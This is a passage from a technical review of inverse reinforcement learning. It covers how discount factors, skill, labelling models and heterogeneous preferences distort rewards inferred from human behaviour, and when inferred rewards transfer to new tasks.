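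Applying the method to people would be harder. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 policies for each kind of demonstrator, and no human could supply that many. Combining data from many people would assume they share a choice model. The method also assumes that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts in different kinds of task.

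An experimenter can also be less certain of the reward with people than in a simulation. The experimenter can pay people according to the points they earn, but has to assume that they pursue the points. This is the same shared-goal assumption, applied to the calibration task, where it may be easier to defend, for instance if the task is short and offers large payments for little effort. Suppose we know that Dev and Ella value money in the same way and are equally consistent. Their choices between small sums at different delays would reveal their discount factors, and the analyst could use these to interpret their choices about the prize correctly.

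Assuming near-optimality helps less with this problem. It rules out the idea that Ella hates prizes. But if the analyst measures optimality with a discount factor of 0.9, the assumption favours the wrong explanation, that Ella places little value on the later prize, because her choices would then seem closer to optimal.

### One reward with different planning horizons

Another approach is to assume that people share a reward and estimate how far ahead each of them looks. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* for demonstrators with different, unknown discount factors. They give the example of doctors who differ in how quickly they take intensive-care patients off a ventilator.

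Yao and colleagues study what happens when an analyst assumes the wrong discount factors for demonstrators who follow the exponential rule. They show that either no reward fits all the demonstrators, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be false. Suppose that in the office task from the previous section, two employees both have Ana's weights, 1 for the office and 0 for signing up, but their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. Their log-odds of signing up are then also 0.5 and 0.9. An analyst who assumes discount factors of 0.5 and 0.7 gets a perfect fit with weights of 2 for the office and −0.5 for signing up, and wrongly concludes that both employees dislike signing up.

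A third employee wouldn't help, because each new person in this task adds one log-odds and one unknown discount factor. In a task with many states, each person adds many action probabilities but still only one unknown discount factor. Yao and colleagues found that with more than two demonstrators, usually only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward. In practice, the true reward and discount factors could then often be recovered.

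This result still depends on a shared reward, which Yao and colleagues assume rather than test. A good fit is even weaker evidence of a shared reward here than when the discount factors are known, because a real difference in goals may have been mistaken for a difference in discount factors.

People may also look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled this with data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. They trained several policies on the same reward, each adding it up over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 and 10 for road crossing). A second model then estimated how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

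The new model, which lets foresight vary by situation, predicted people's actions correctly 64.7 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 per cent in the highway task. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight managed 54.9 and 62.9 per cent. Keeping the mixture of foresight depths fixed within each episode gave 61.7 and 67.5 per cent, so letting it vary improved the predictions. But a method that copied people's actions without inferring any reward did better still, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent.

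Kim and colleagues report that their inferred reward correlates with the standard method's reward at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task. Repeated runs of a single method correlated only slightly better, at 0.80 to 0.88 for the new method, which suggests that the inferred reward didn't depend heavily on the planning assumption. The correlations between the two methods are not evidence that the participants shared a goal, because they compare methods applied to the same behaviour rather than one person's reward with another's.

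The model also assumes that one reward is shared across planning depths, so someone who wanted something different could appear to be planning to a different depth. Kim and colleagues looked for outside evidence by comparing inferred depth with questionnaire responses. In the crossing task, more anxious people had inferred depths that varied less (a correlation of −0.30), but after adjusting for task scores the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would not show whether anxious people plan differently or care more about avoiding collisions.

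A more direct test would change how far ahead a person can plan while keeping the points rule the same. Kim and colleagues suggest using time pressure. If the person's inferred reward then changed but their inferred planning depth did not, the change in reward would probably reflect a change in foresight rather than in goal.

### Skill that looks like a goal

Unskilled people can seem to want the results of their mistakes. Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2024), in *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making*, give an example from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Players had to reach a target arrangement within one and a half times the minimum number of moves. Some got no feedback, some saw whether each move was good or bad, and some got this feedback and an intermediate arrangement to aim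 for.

With four disks, players solved 58 per cent of the puzzles without feedback, 91.5 per cent with feedback on moves, and 94 per cent with both kinds of help. Gupta and colleagues then inferred a reward for each group from the second half of its trials, treating players as optimal apart from random errors. The 81 arrangements form three regions, and the target was never in the region where players started. For players without feedback, the inferred reward was high in the wrong region as well as the right one. With more help, it became concentrated around the target.

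The players without feedback probably did not want to reach the wrong region. Gupta and colleagues attribute those rewards mainly to failed attempts, and the differences between groups shrank when the analysis included only successful attempts.

However, the groups' assigned objectives were not exactly the same. The puzzle's target was the same, but players with feedback also gained 2 points for each good move and lost 2 for each bad one, and those with an intermediate arrangement gained 5 points for reaching it. All the groups then played a five-disk version with the same scoring rule and no feedback, which allows a cleaner comparison. The inferred rewards still differed, although less clearly, and the differences again shrank when failed attempts were left out. The group trained with both kinds of help solved 54 per cent of these puzzles, while the group trained without feedback solved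 28 per cent.

Using only successful attempts works here because the experimenters know the target. It isn't a general solution, because if we don't know what someone wants, we can't tell which of their attempts failed.

Psychologists who measure ability often assume the opposite. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, describe an earlier model that gives every test-taker the same goal and reward and treats differences in consistency, β, as differences in ability. They warn that differences in goals, strategy or understanding of the task may then affect the estimated β. Their own model also gives everyone the same values for actions and interprets β as ability. In records from an educational science game, players with a higher β earned more reward and completed more tasks. This supports β as a measure of success at the game, but someone who preferred to explore could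 also get a low β.

The three labellers from the first section show how large this error can be. Labeller 3 gave more weight to brevity than labeller 1 but was not careless. If an analyst fixes labeller 1's weights for everyone and estimates only β, from equal numbers of the 150-word and 50-word comparisons, labeller 3 appears about a fifth as consistent as labeller 1. Methods that estimate each demonstrator's expertise alongside a common reward can make the same mistake.

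### One reward, two ways of labelling

Labellers can also interpret the question differently. In some studies, they compare short clips of behaviour, and the analyst usually assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return and propose that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

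If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the most reward that anyone could earn from that point on. Under either model, the preference between two clips follows the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The partial-return model applies it to the difference in total reward, and the regret model to the difference in regret, with lower regret preferred.

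Suppose a walker starts five steps from a destination and each step costs 1. In the first clip, the walker takes two steps towards the destination, and in the second, two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so someone who judges by partial return has no preference. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so someone who judges by regret prefers the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

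The two ways of judging can produce opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash −5, the first car can no longer avoid crashing, and the second driver could not have done better. A labeller who judges by partial return scores the first clip 0 and the second −1, and so chooses the first 73 per cent of the time. A labeller who judges by regret assigns the first clip a regret of 5 and the second 0, and so chooses the second 99 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumed that both judged by partial return would conclude that a scrape is worth −1 to the first labeller and +5 to the second.

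Skill complicates this further, because judging by regret requires knowing what a good driver could have done. A labeller who judges by regret might wrongly believe that the first car can still stop and that the second could have escaped without a scrape. They would then assign no regret to the first clip and a regret of 1 to the second, and would prefer the first clip 73 per cent of the time, exactly as someone who judges by partial return would.

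Judging by regret also brings back the ambiguity from reward shaping, even when people compare single steps, because shaping leaves regret unchanged. If Ana and Cara judged single steps by regret with a discount factor of 0.5, they would give the same labels. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels identify a reward with the same best policies as the true reward, which is a weaker result than identifying the reward weights.

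In a grid-world task with human labellers, Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted labels better than the partial-return model and led to policies that served people's preferences better. This result describes the labels overall, so some labellers may still have judged by partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that training or the design of the labelling screen can influence which way they judge.

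The two models agree if both clips begin in the same state, have predictable results and continue until the task ends. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions if nothing follows them. If the conversation continues, one labeller may judge only the answer on the screen while another considers how it will affect the rest of the conversation.

### How much a wrong choice model matters

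No choice model is exactly right for anyone. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small errors in the choice model can cause either small or large errors in the inferred reward. They measure the error in the choice model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the assumed and actual probabilities of each action agree and grows as they differ more.

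In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the assumed model by as little as we like, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest that their permitted range allows. If that range is unbounded, the error can be arbitrarily large. Every recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take, so the error doesn't depend on an unlucky sample.

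The proof relies on a contrived demonstrator whose probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the data. A person might be slightly more likely to steer at 12.31 degrees than the model predicts, but they would probably also be more likely to steer at 12.32.

Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. On average over possible sets of data, the squared error in the reward parameters is at most

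(2/c) × the average divergence between the actual and assumed policies

where c measures how sharply the data distinguish between rewards. The average covers the states the person visits and uses their true reward. For this result, the reward must be identifiable. The logarithm of each action's probability must also curve downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least an amount set by c, under both the actual and the assumed policy. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues consider this natural for many kinds of behaviour but give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

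The error in the reward is therefore small on average if the error in the model is small and c is not too close to zero. But a wrong discount factor may be a large error. In Ella's case, the divergence at the moment of choice is 0.29, and the analyst underestimates the value of the later prize by more than two thirds. Hong and colleagues give a general upper limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but for Ella's choice that limit is 90, which is too high to be useful.

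Hong and colleagues also tested people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. Ten people played, and many didn't allow properly for gravity, so they crashed before moving far enough sideways. An analyst who assumed skilled play could easily mistake the crash sites for where the players wanted to land. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the human players, the error in the inferred position fell steadily, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large one in the reward.

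This experiment combined all ten people's games into a single policy, so it shows the effect of their common bias but not of differences between them. When an analyst compares two people, each inferred reward has its own error, and the errors may be in opposite directions. The difference between the rewards is evidence of different goals only if it is larger than the two errors could produce together. To estimate those errors, the analyst again needs to see how each person behaves on a task where it is safe to assume what they want.

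## When an inferred reward carries over to another task

An analyst who applies findings about how people plan in one task to another task has to assume that something about those people stays the same. Most uses of an inferred reward rely on the similar assumption that a person's reward weights don't change with the task. Even if the weights stay the same, the inferred weights can fail in the new task, because an error in them that made no difference in the old task may matter there.

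### Prediction and training

An inferred reward can carry over to a new task in two senses. In predictive transfer, the inferred reward, combined with a choice model, predicts what the same person will do in the new task. In training transfer, an agent trained on the inferred reward in the new task scores well under the person's true reward.

Regret measures training transfer. The previous section used regret to score a short clip, but it can also score a whole policy:

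regret = V(best policy) − V(policy trained on the inferred reward)

Here V is the total discounted true reward that a policy earns in the new task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if the regret is at most ε in all of them. Computing regret requires the true reward, which an experimenter can know in a simulation but not with people. Predictions are easier to check because the experimenter only has to watch what the person does.

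In the office task, an inferred reward can carry over well enough to train an agent but still mispredict a person's behaviour. Suppose an algorithm observes Ana at γ = 0.5 and returns Cara's weights, −2 for the office and 1.5 for signing up. These fit Ana's behaviour perfectly, although her true weights are 1 and 0. If half of all desk requests then start to fail, an agent trained on Cara's weights signs up every evening, because signing up is worth 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1 under those weights. That is also the best policy for Ana, so the regret is 0. But the same weights predict that Ana signs up on 73 per cent of evenings, and she does so on only 56 per cent.

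If γ rises to 0.9 instead, signing up is worth 1.5 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.3 under Cara's weights, so the agent never signs up. Ana loses every future office day, which gives a regret of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, the largest possible.

Prediction can also succeed where training fails. The method in Shah and colleagues' simulations that assumed nothing about rewards or planning is an example.

Training transfer doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, because doubling them all leaves the best policy unchanged. For predictive transfer, the analyst needs to know the scale, as well as how consistent the person is in the new task and how far ahead they look.

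### Why good imitation is not enough

Cara's weights exactly reproduce Ana's behaviour in the original task, so perfect imitation in that task is not evidence of either kind of transfer. Modern methods can also train an agent to imitate a demonstrator without producing a usable reward.

Many of these methods are adversarial, meaning they train two neural networks in turn. A discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward for moves the discriminator rates as closer to the demonstrator's. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) used this approach with a simulated robot arm in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. The demonstrator reached for a target behind a wall while keeping the arm close to a set speed, and the agent learned to do the same. But when the researchers used the final reward to train a new agent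 from scratch, on the same task with the same target, the new agent reached the target without learning the right speed. The learned reward for speed correlated at only 0.18 with the true one.

A likely reason is that the reward kept changing as the agent improved. By the end, the discriminator only had to distinguish the demonstrator from an agent that already performed well, so the final reward may have been poorly suited to an agent just starting to learn.

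*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) gives an example of a reward that works in the original task but not elsewhere. The example uses a simulated two-legged runner, sometimes with its front or rear leg disabled. The table shows the average score of agents trained on a reward learned from one version of the runner. The last row gives the scores of the expert agents that supplied the demonstrations.

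| Reward learned from | Score with rear leg disabled | Score with front leg disabled | Score with both legs working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear leg disabled | 4,867 | 533 | 3,159 |
| Front leg disabled | 832 | 5,319 | 3,352 |
| Both legs working | 2,684 | 3,018 | 6,212 |
| Expert | 5,052 | 5,499 | 6,420 |

An agent optimizing each reward scores nearly as well as the expert on the version the reward was inferred from. With the other leg disabled, an agent optimizing the same reward scores as little as a tenth of what the expert does. The true objectives were similar in all three versions, so different goals don't explain the failures.

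### How different the training environments need to be

In theory, an analyst can avoid such failures by identifying the reward more precisely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in earlier work that a reward carries over without loss to a whole range of new environments if and only if the data identify it up to a constant. To identify it this precisely, an analyst can restrict the reward or observe demonstrators in two environments that meet the rank condition.

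However, an algorithm with a limited number of demonstrations can only find a reward under which the demonstrators are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that such a reward can be as wrong as possible.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In one training environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the demonstrator does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount δ. The two environments meet the rank condition for any δ above zero.

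Suppose the algorithm returns the true reward with its sign reversed. Actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other, so the demonstrators are at least nearly optimal under the reversed reward too. If δ is 0.01, the demonstrator in state 0 picks the better action 50.2 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent under the reversed reward. An observer would need about 50,000 choices in that state for this gap to reach two standard errors.

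The mistake reduces the agent's reward in a new environment where actions affect the state. From state 0 the agent can stay or move to state 1, which it can never leave. An agent trained on the reversed reward nearly always stays in state 0, and its average regret is about 4.81, including a bonus for varied actions. All of this regret comes from the half of runs that start in state 0, where the agent loses about 9.6 of a possible 15.5. The transition rule printed in the paper puts the choice in state 1 instead. This is probably a misprint, because that rule would give a regret of just over 1.

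Each training environment has its own set of shaping terms, and two environments can meet the rank condition even if their sets are almost the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace this yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are. Each set can be pictured as a flat surface in the space of all rewards, and the principal angles between two surfaces describe how far one tilts away from the other. The smallest angle is always zero because both sets contain the constants, so the useful measure is the next smallest angle, θ.

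If each demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the inferred reward by at most ε̂, then the regret in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the environments, the range of possible rewards and the randomness of the choices. In the office task at γ = 0.5, θ is 12.5 degrees between a version in which all desk requests succeed and one in which half fail. If only one request in ten fails, θ is 2.3 degrees. With the same constants, the limit on regret is then about 29 times higher, although both pairs of environments meet the rank condition.

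A reward inferred from demonstrations in a single environment carries over approximately to environments that are similar enough, as measured by the largest principal angle. So an experimenter should either choose training tasks that differ greatly from one another or apply the reward only to tasks much like the original.

In simulations on a windy grid, one demonstrator faced a north wind and another an east wind. The researchers then tested the inferred reward with a south wind and with rearranged controls. As expected, stronger training winds, which made the two training environments more different, reduced regret in both tests.

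The formula is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting the actual regret. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.9 and λ is 1, the limit contains a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The limit also gets weaker as demonstrators become more consistent, because their choices then reveal less about the reward.

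*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the training environments. The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment. It then repeatedly picks the environment in which the best policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The worst regret across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. Villin and colleagues report that their method learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

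All of these guarantees require the reward to be the same in every training environment. This is an assumption even when one person supplies all the demonstrations, but an experiment can test it.

### One points rule under three kinds of dynamics

Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, ran such a test with eight people aged 20 to 26. Participants pushed or pulled a fixed handle to steer a cursor up or down as it crossed a screen in about 1.7 seconds. The scoring rule never changed. Landing exactly on the target earned 100 points, and the score fell with the square of the distance from it. Effort did not lower the score, so any reluctance to push or pull hard came from the participants.

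The dynamics took three forms. In the linear setting, the cursor responded to the force on the handle. In the cliff setting, a strong downward force also acted on the cursor whenever it fell below the middle of the screen. The third setting combined the cliff with random disturbances, small in one block of trials and large in another. Each block had 50 practice trials and 300 scored trials, and the researchers analysed the last 200 successful ones. In the cliff blocks, they used only trials that began above the cliff.

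Berniker and colleagues modelled each person's reward as the points minus penalties on the cursor's position and speed, the force on the handle and the rate at which that force changed. They took the weight on the final position from the points rule, and fitted six other weights and the person's motor noise to behaviour in the linear setting alone. They then calculated the best behaviour under those weights in the other settings and compared it with what the person did.

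The table shows the cursor's average peak height above the middle of the screen and the correlation between the actual and predicted paths. The last column counts significant differences between each person and their own model. The researchers tested four measures for each of the eight people, making 32 comparisons in each block.

| Setting | Highest point, people | Highest point, model | Correlation of paths | Significant differences out of 32 |
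|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (used for fitting) | 2.57 cm | 2.63 cm | 0.97 | 19 |
| Cliff | 2.60 cm | 3.06 cm | 0.94 | 25 |
| Cliff, small disturbances | 7.02 cm | 8.94 cm | 0.88 | 29 |
| Cliff, large disturbances | 10.0 cm | 11.68 cm | 0.95 | 27 |

The models predicted the main trend, that people would steer higher above the cliff as the disturbances grew. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the actual and predicted paths started at similar heights and ended near the same target. Forces were harder to predict. When the researchers combined position and force, the correlation was only 0.64 under large disturbances.

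The model of effort was inadequate even before the task changed, since 19 of the 32 comparisons already showed a significant difference in the linear setting, where the researchers had fitted the weights. The last column therefore does not establish that people's sense of effort changed with the dynamics. With about 200 trials per person in each block, even small errors could also be statistically significant.

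Berniker and colleagues concluded that they could neither establish nor rule out a constant sense of effort. The cost function may have lacked important terms, people may not have practised enough to behave optimally, or their effort weights may really have changed. The researchers compared each person only with that person's own model. Testing each person against the other seven models too would have shown whether the fitted weights captured anything specific to that person.

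### Whether consistency carries over

Predicting behaviour in a new task also requires a value for β, and an analyst may be tempted to reuse the value from the old task. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested whether this kind of parameter carries over. In a single session, 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three tasks in which they had to learn the best choices from feedback:

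- In the butterfly task, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. The right answer earned a reward 70 per cent of the time, and the wrong one 30 per cent of the time.
- In the box task, one of two boxes had a 75 per cent chance of containing a coin and the other was always empty. The boxes swapped roles without warning.
- In the button task, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture. The feedback was always accurate, but there were up to five pictures to remember at once.

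Eckstein and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person in each task. A learning rate is how much a single outcome changes a person's estimate of an option's value. Decision noise is 1/β, so a higher value means more random choices. The table shows the averages.

| Parameter | Butterfly task | Box task | Button task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise (1/β) | 0.095 | 0.33 | Measured differently |
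| Learning rate after a good outcome | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after a bad outcome | Fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

The same people's decision noise was about three and a half times as high in the box task as in the butterfly task. For every parameter, the values varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task. The differences also suited the tasks. For example, fast learning helps when the boxes can swap at any time.

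A parameter could still carry over in a weaker sense if people who are noisier than others in one task are also noisier in another. After adjusting for age, noise in the butterfly task predicted noise in the box task (standardised coefficient 0.28) and in the button task (0.19). Noise in the box task didn't predict noise in the button task.

Learning rates carried over less well. The rate after good outcomes followed the same pattern as noise, with coefficients of 0.13 and 0.23 linking the butterfly task to the other two tasks and no significant relationship between those two. The rates after bad outcomes in the box and button tasks were slightly negatively related. Between childhood and adulthood, this rate dipped and then rose in the box task, but mostly rose in the button task. A bad outcome always meant a mistake in the button task, whereas in the box task it was often just bad luck.

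Estimation error could also make parameters look unstable, so the researchers simulated people whose parameters were identical in all three tasks. Using the same analysis, they correctly found that the simulated parameters carried over. For most parameters and pairs of tasks, the correlation between tasks was significantly lower in real people than in the simulation.

These are learning parameters, not reward weights. The models assume that everyone wants the coins and correct answers, so the results are not evidence that people's goals changed between tasks. They do show that treating β as fixed is risky.

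The risk is greatest when an analyst combines tasks to work out the weights. When Ana's consistency halved between the two discount factors and the analyst didn't notice, Ana seemed to dislike the office slightly. If her consistency fell by a factor of three and a half, her inferred office weight would be about −0.6, when the true weight is 1. Measuring β in a separate calibration task would help only a little if the link between tasks is as weak as in this study. Estimating β for each person in each task is safer. Villin and colleagues assume β is known and show that a wrong value adds an error to their guarantees.

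### Separating a common reward from the task

Most tasks have their own objective, so the whole reward can't stay the same across tasks. Berniker and colleagues dealt with this by treating the points as known and inferring only the cost of effort. Glazer and colleagues use the same division to learn from several tasks at once. They assume the total reward is a known reward for the task plus an unknown common reward for how to behave while doing it. For instance, a household robot should handle objects gently whether it is mopping the floor or taking out the rubbish.

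Their method trains a separate agent for each task, but the agents share one network for the common reward. Because that network has to help distinguish demonstrators from agents in every task, it is less likely to learn patterns specific to one task. The researchers tested two common rewards with the robot arm, one for moving at a set speed and one for keeping the size of the control signals close to a set value.

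The method worked only when the training tasks varied enough. When it learned from one task with five target positions, new agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the desired speed with new targets in the same task. In other tasks, they reached 20 to 50 per cent.

The researchers then used six tasks with five targets each, and tested the reward on a task that was not among them. New agents completed the task 98.9 per cent of the time and moved at an average speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. The correlation between the learned and true rewards for speed rose to 0.88.

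This success depended on knowing the task reward. A method for learning each task's whole reward completed the new task only 67.5 per cent of the time, even with demonstrations of that task. With people, the analyst may be wrong about the task reward. If participants misread the points rule, the inferred common reward could include the effects of their misreading.

Gui and Doshi's method doesn't need a known task reward. It is designed to learn a simplified description of the state that means the same thing in every task. A shared network compresses each state into a few numbers, and a separate network for each task tries to reconstruct the original state from them. A discriminator then compares the demonstrator and the agent using only these numbers, and the learned reward also depends only on them. In the running tasks, the compressed states depended most on forward speed, which matters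 whichever leg is disabled.

Using a reward learned from two runners, one with a disabled front leg and one with a disabled rear leg, new agents with both legs working scored 5,835, or 91 per cent of the expert's score. Agents using a reward learned from either runner alone reached about half the expert's score, and the best competing method reached 70 per cent. For a four-legged robot with new pairs of legs disabled, the method reached 87 and 88 per cent, compared with 77 and 73 per cent for the best competing method.

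Gui and Doshi also trained a simulated care robot to scratch a person's itch, using a reward learned from feeding tasks. The robot scored −3.82, compared with −1.18 for an expert and −10.07 for the best competing method. But the researchers gave every method an extra reward for reaching the right spot, so the demonstrations supplied only part of the objective.

Performance in the source tasks again predicted transfer poorly. One setting in the method limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change. With this setting at 1, agents did better in both source tasks than they did at 10, but they scored only 3,228 in the new task, compared with 5,835 at 10. Gui and Doshi's main result uses 10. An analyst who saw only the source-task results would have preferred the worse setting, and with human demonstrators there would be no true score in the new task to reveal the mistake.

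Gui and Doshi's theory is similarly limited, since it guarantees transfer only if experts in the old and new tasks spend similar amounts of time in each compressed state. To check this, they had to use experts in the new task, whom an analyst would not normally have.

In both studies, the demonstrators were agents that the researchers had trained. Glazer and colleagues gave all of theirs the same common reward, so the method had one to find. People who do different tasks may have no such common reward, and a method that assumes one exists will still return an answer.

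## When one reward can be fitted to several people

An analyst who fits one set of reward weights to several people can treat it as everyone's reward, up to scale, if four conditions hold:

- People have the same trade-off direction.
- The choice model is right for each person, or wrong in the same way for all of them.
- The features mean the same thing to everyone.
- The pairs or tasks that people receive do not depend on how consistent they are.

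The last condition is easy to overlook, because it can fail even when everyone wants exactly the same thing.

### How pooling goes wrong among people who agree

Suppose two labellers both have weights of (1, 1) for accuracy and brevity, so each counts a correct fact as worth 100 words. The careful one, with β = 2, judges only pairs that differ in accuracy, and has log-odds of 2 of choosing an answer with one more correct fact. The careless one, with β = 0.5, judges only pairs that differ in length, and has log-odds of 0.5 of choosing an answer 100 words shorter. An analyst who pools the labels and fixes β at 1 gets weights of (2, 0.5), a ratio of 4 to 1, and wrongly concludes that people count a fact as worth 400 words. Collecting more labels in the same way would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

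This could happen if an employer sends technical questions to specialists and style questions to everyone else. Scale-only pooling doesn't solve the problem, because if each labeller can have any consistency, any ratio between the weights fits the data. Both labellers need to judge both kinds of pair to determine the ratio.

If pairs are allocated to labellers at random, and the pairs differ by either one fact or 100 words, the pooled weights are equal again, at 1.11 each. But random allocation isn't always enough. If the pairs differ by either four facts or 50 words, the pooled weights are 0.69 for accuracy and 1.21 for brevity, so a fact appears to be worth only 57 words. This happens because no single β describes a mix of careful and careless labels for both large and small differences. Scale-only pooling gets the right answer here, because each labeller has judged both kinds of pair.

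Pooling also fails if the choice model suits one person better than another. Dev and Ella, from the example about prizes, both value the later prize at 3, but Ella is less patient. Dev waits 77 per cent of the time and Ella 41 per cent, which gives a pooled rate of 59 per cent. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for both infers a value of 1.87, which predicts neither person's choices. If both were as impatient as Ella, the inferred value would still be wrong, but it would predict both people's choices at the same delay.

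Finally, people may perceive the features differently. Suppose a specialist and a novice both have weights of (1, 1), but the novice recognises only half of the correct facts as correct. The novice's labels then fit weights of about (0.5, 1), as if a fact were worth 50 words, even though the two labellers differ only in what they know. An experimenter could detect this by asking both to mark the facts they believe are correct.

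### What a pooled reward recovers when people differ

Suppose people want different things. Half of the labellers choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.4. The pooled probability is 0.65, which gives pooled log-odds of 0.62. The two groups' log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, with a mean of 0.90. The pooled reward difference is therefore nearly a third smaller than the average of the labellers' differences, and it matches neither group's difference.

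The gap arises because probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a very strong preference changes the labels little more than a fairly strong one. Pooling can reverse the average preference. If 40 per cent of labellers choose A with probability 0.99 and the rest choose it with probability 0.15, the mean log-odds favour A by 0.80, but B gets slightly more than half the labels.

A better algorithm could not always correct for this. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that for any algorithm and any size of error, there is a population whose average reward the algorithm gets wrong by at least that much, even with unlimited labels. Their proof compares populations that produce identical data. The table gives examples based on their formula, and each population in it has two groups of equal size.

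| Population | Reward of B minus A, group 1 | Reward of B minus A, group 2 | Average | Share of labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1/3 |
| Group 1 strongly prefers B | 6.91 | −0.69 | 3.11 | 1/3 |
| Group 1 prefers B even more strongly | 13.82 | −0.69 | 6.56 | 1/3 |

An algorithm given only the fact that A received a third of the labels must give the same answer for all three populations. The average can be as large as we like, so every answer is badly wrong for some population.

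The theorem does not rule out success with a particular population. Procaccia and colleagues note that the problem can become solvable when labellers compare enough different answers. The theorem also assumes that nobody recorded which labels came from the same person.

The average reward is also hard to interpret because the theorem sets β to 1 for everyone. Labellers with log-odds of 2.20 may have stronger preferences than others, or they may just choose more carefully. If the labellers who usually choose A in the first example are twice as consistent as the others, the average reward difference is 0.35 instead of 0.90.

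A pooled fit does recover each answer's average win rate, which is how often labellers prefer it to the other answers in the data. Procaccia and colleagues show that the fitted rewards reproduce these win rates exactly, apart from the effect of a penalty that keeps the rewards from growing too large. Ranking answers by win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every other candidate they rank below it.

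The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data. In one of Procaccia and colleagues' examples, 40 per cent of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, 30 per cent rank them C, A, B, and the rest rank them B, C, A. Given the preference strengths in the example, A has the highest win rate. Adding an exact copy of C moves B into first place, because B beats C 64 per cent of the time and A beats C only 45 per cent. The copy adds no information about what anyone wants, and it would not affect the ranking if everyone shared one reward and the choice model were right.

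In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. They estimated a reward for each political group and calculated how a single reward fitted to all the groups together would rank the options. In 306 questions, or 20 per cent, they could change the ranking by changing how often each option appeared in comparisons, and in 136 they could change the top option. These figures depend on the assumed choice model, since the surveys recorded answers rather than pairwise labels.

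A pooled reward can also favour an option that few people want. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win slightly more than half of comparisons against either of the other lengths, so the pooled reward ranks them first.

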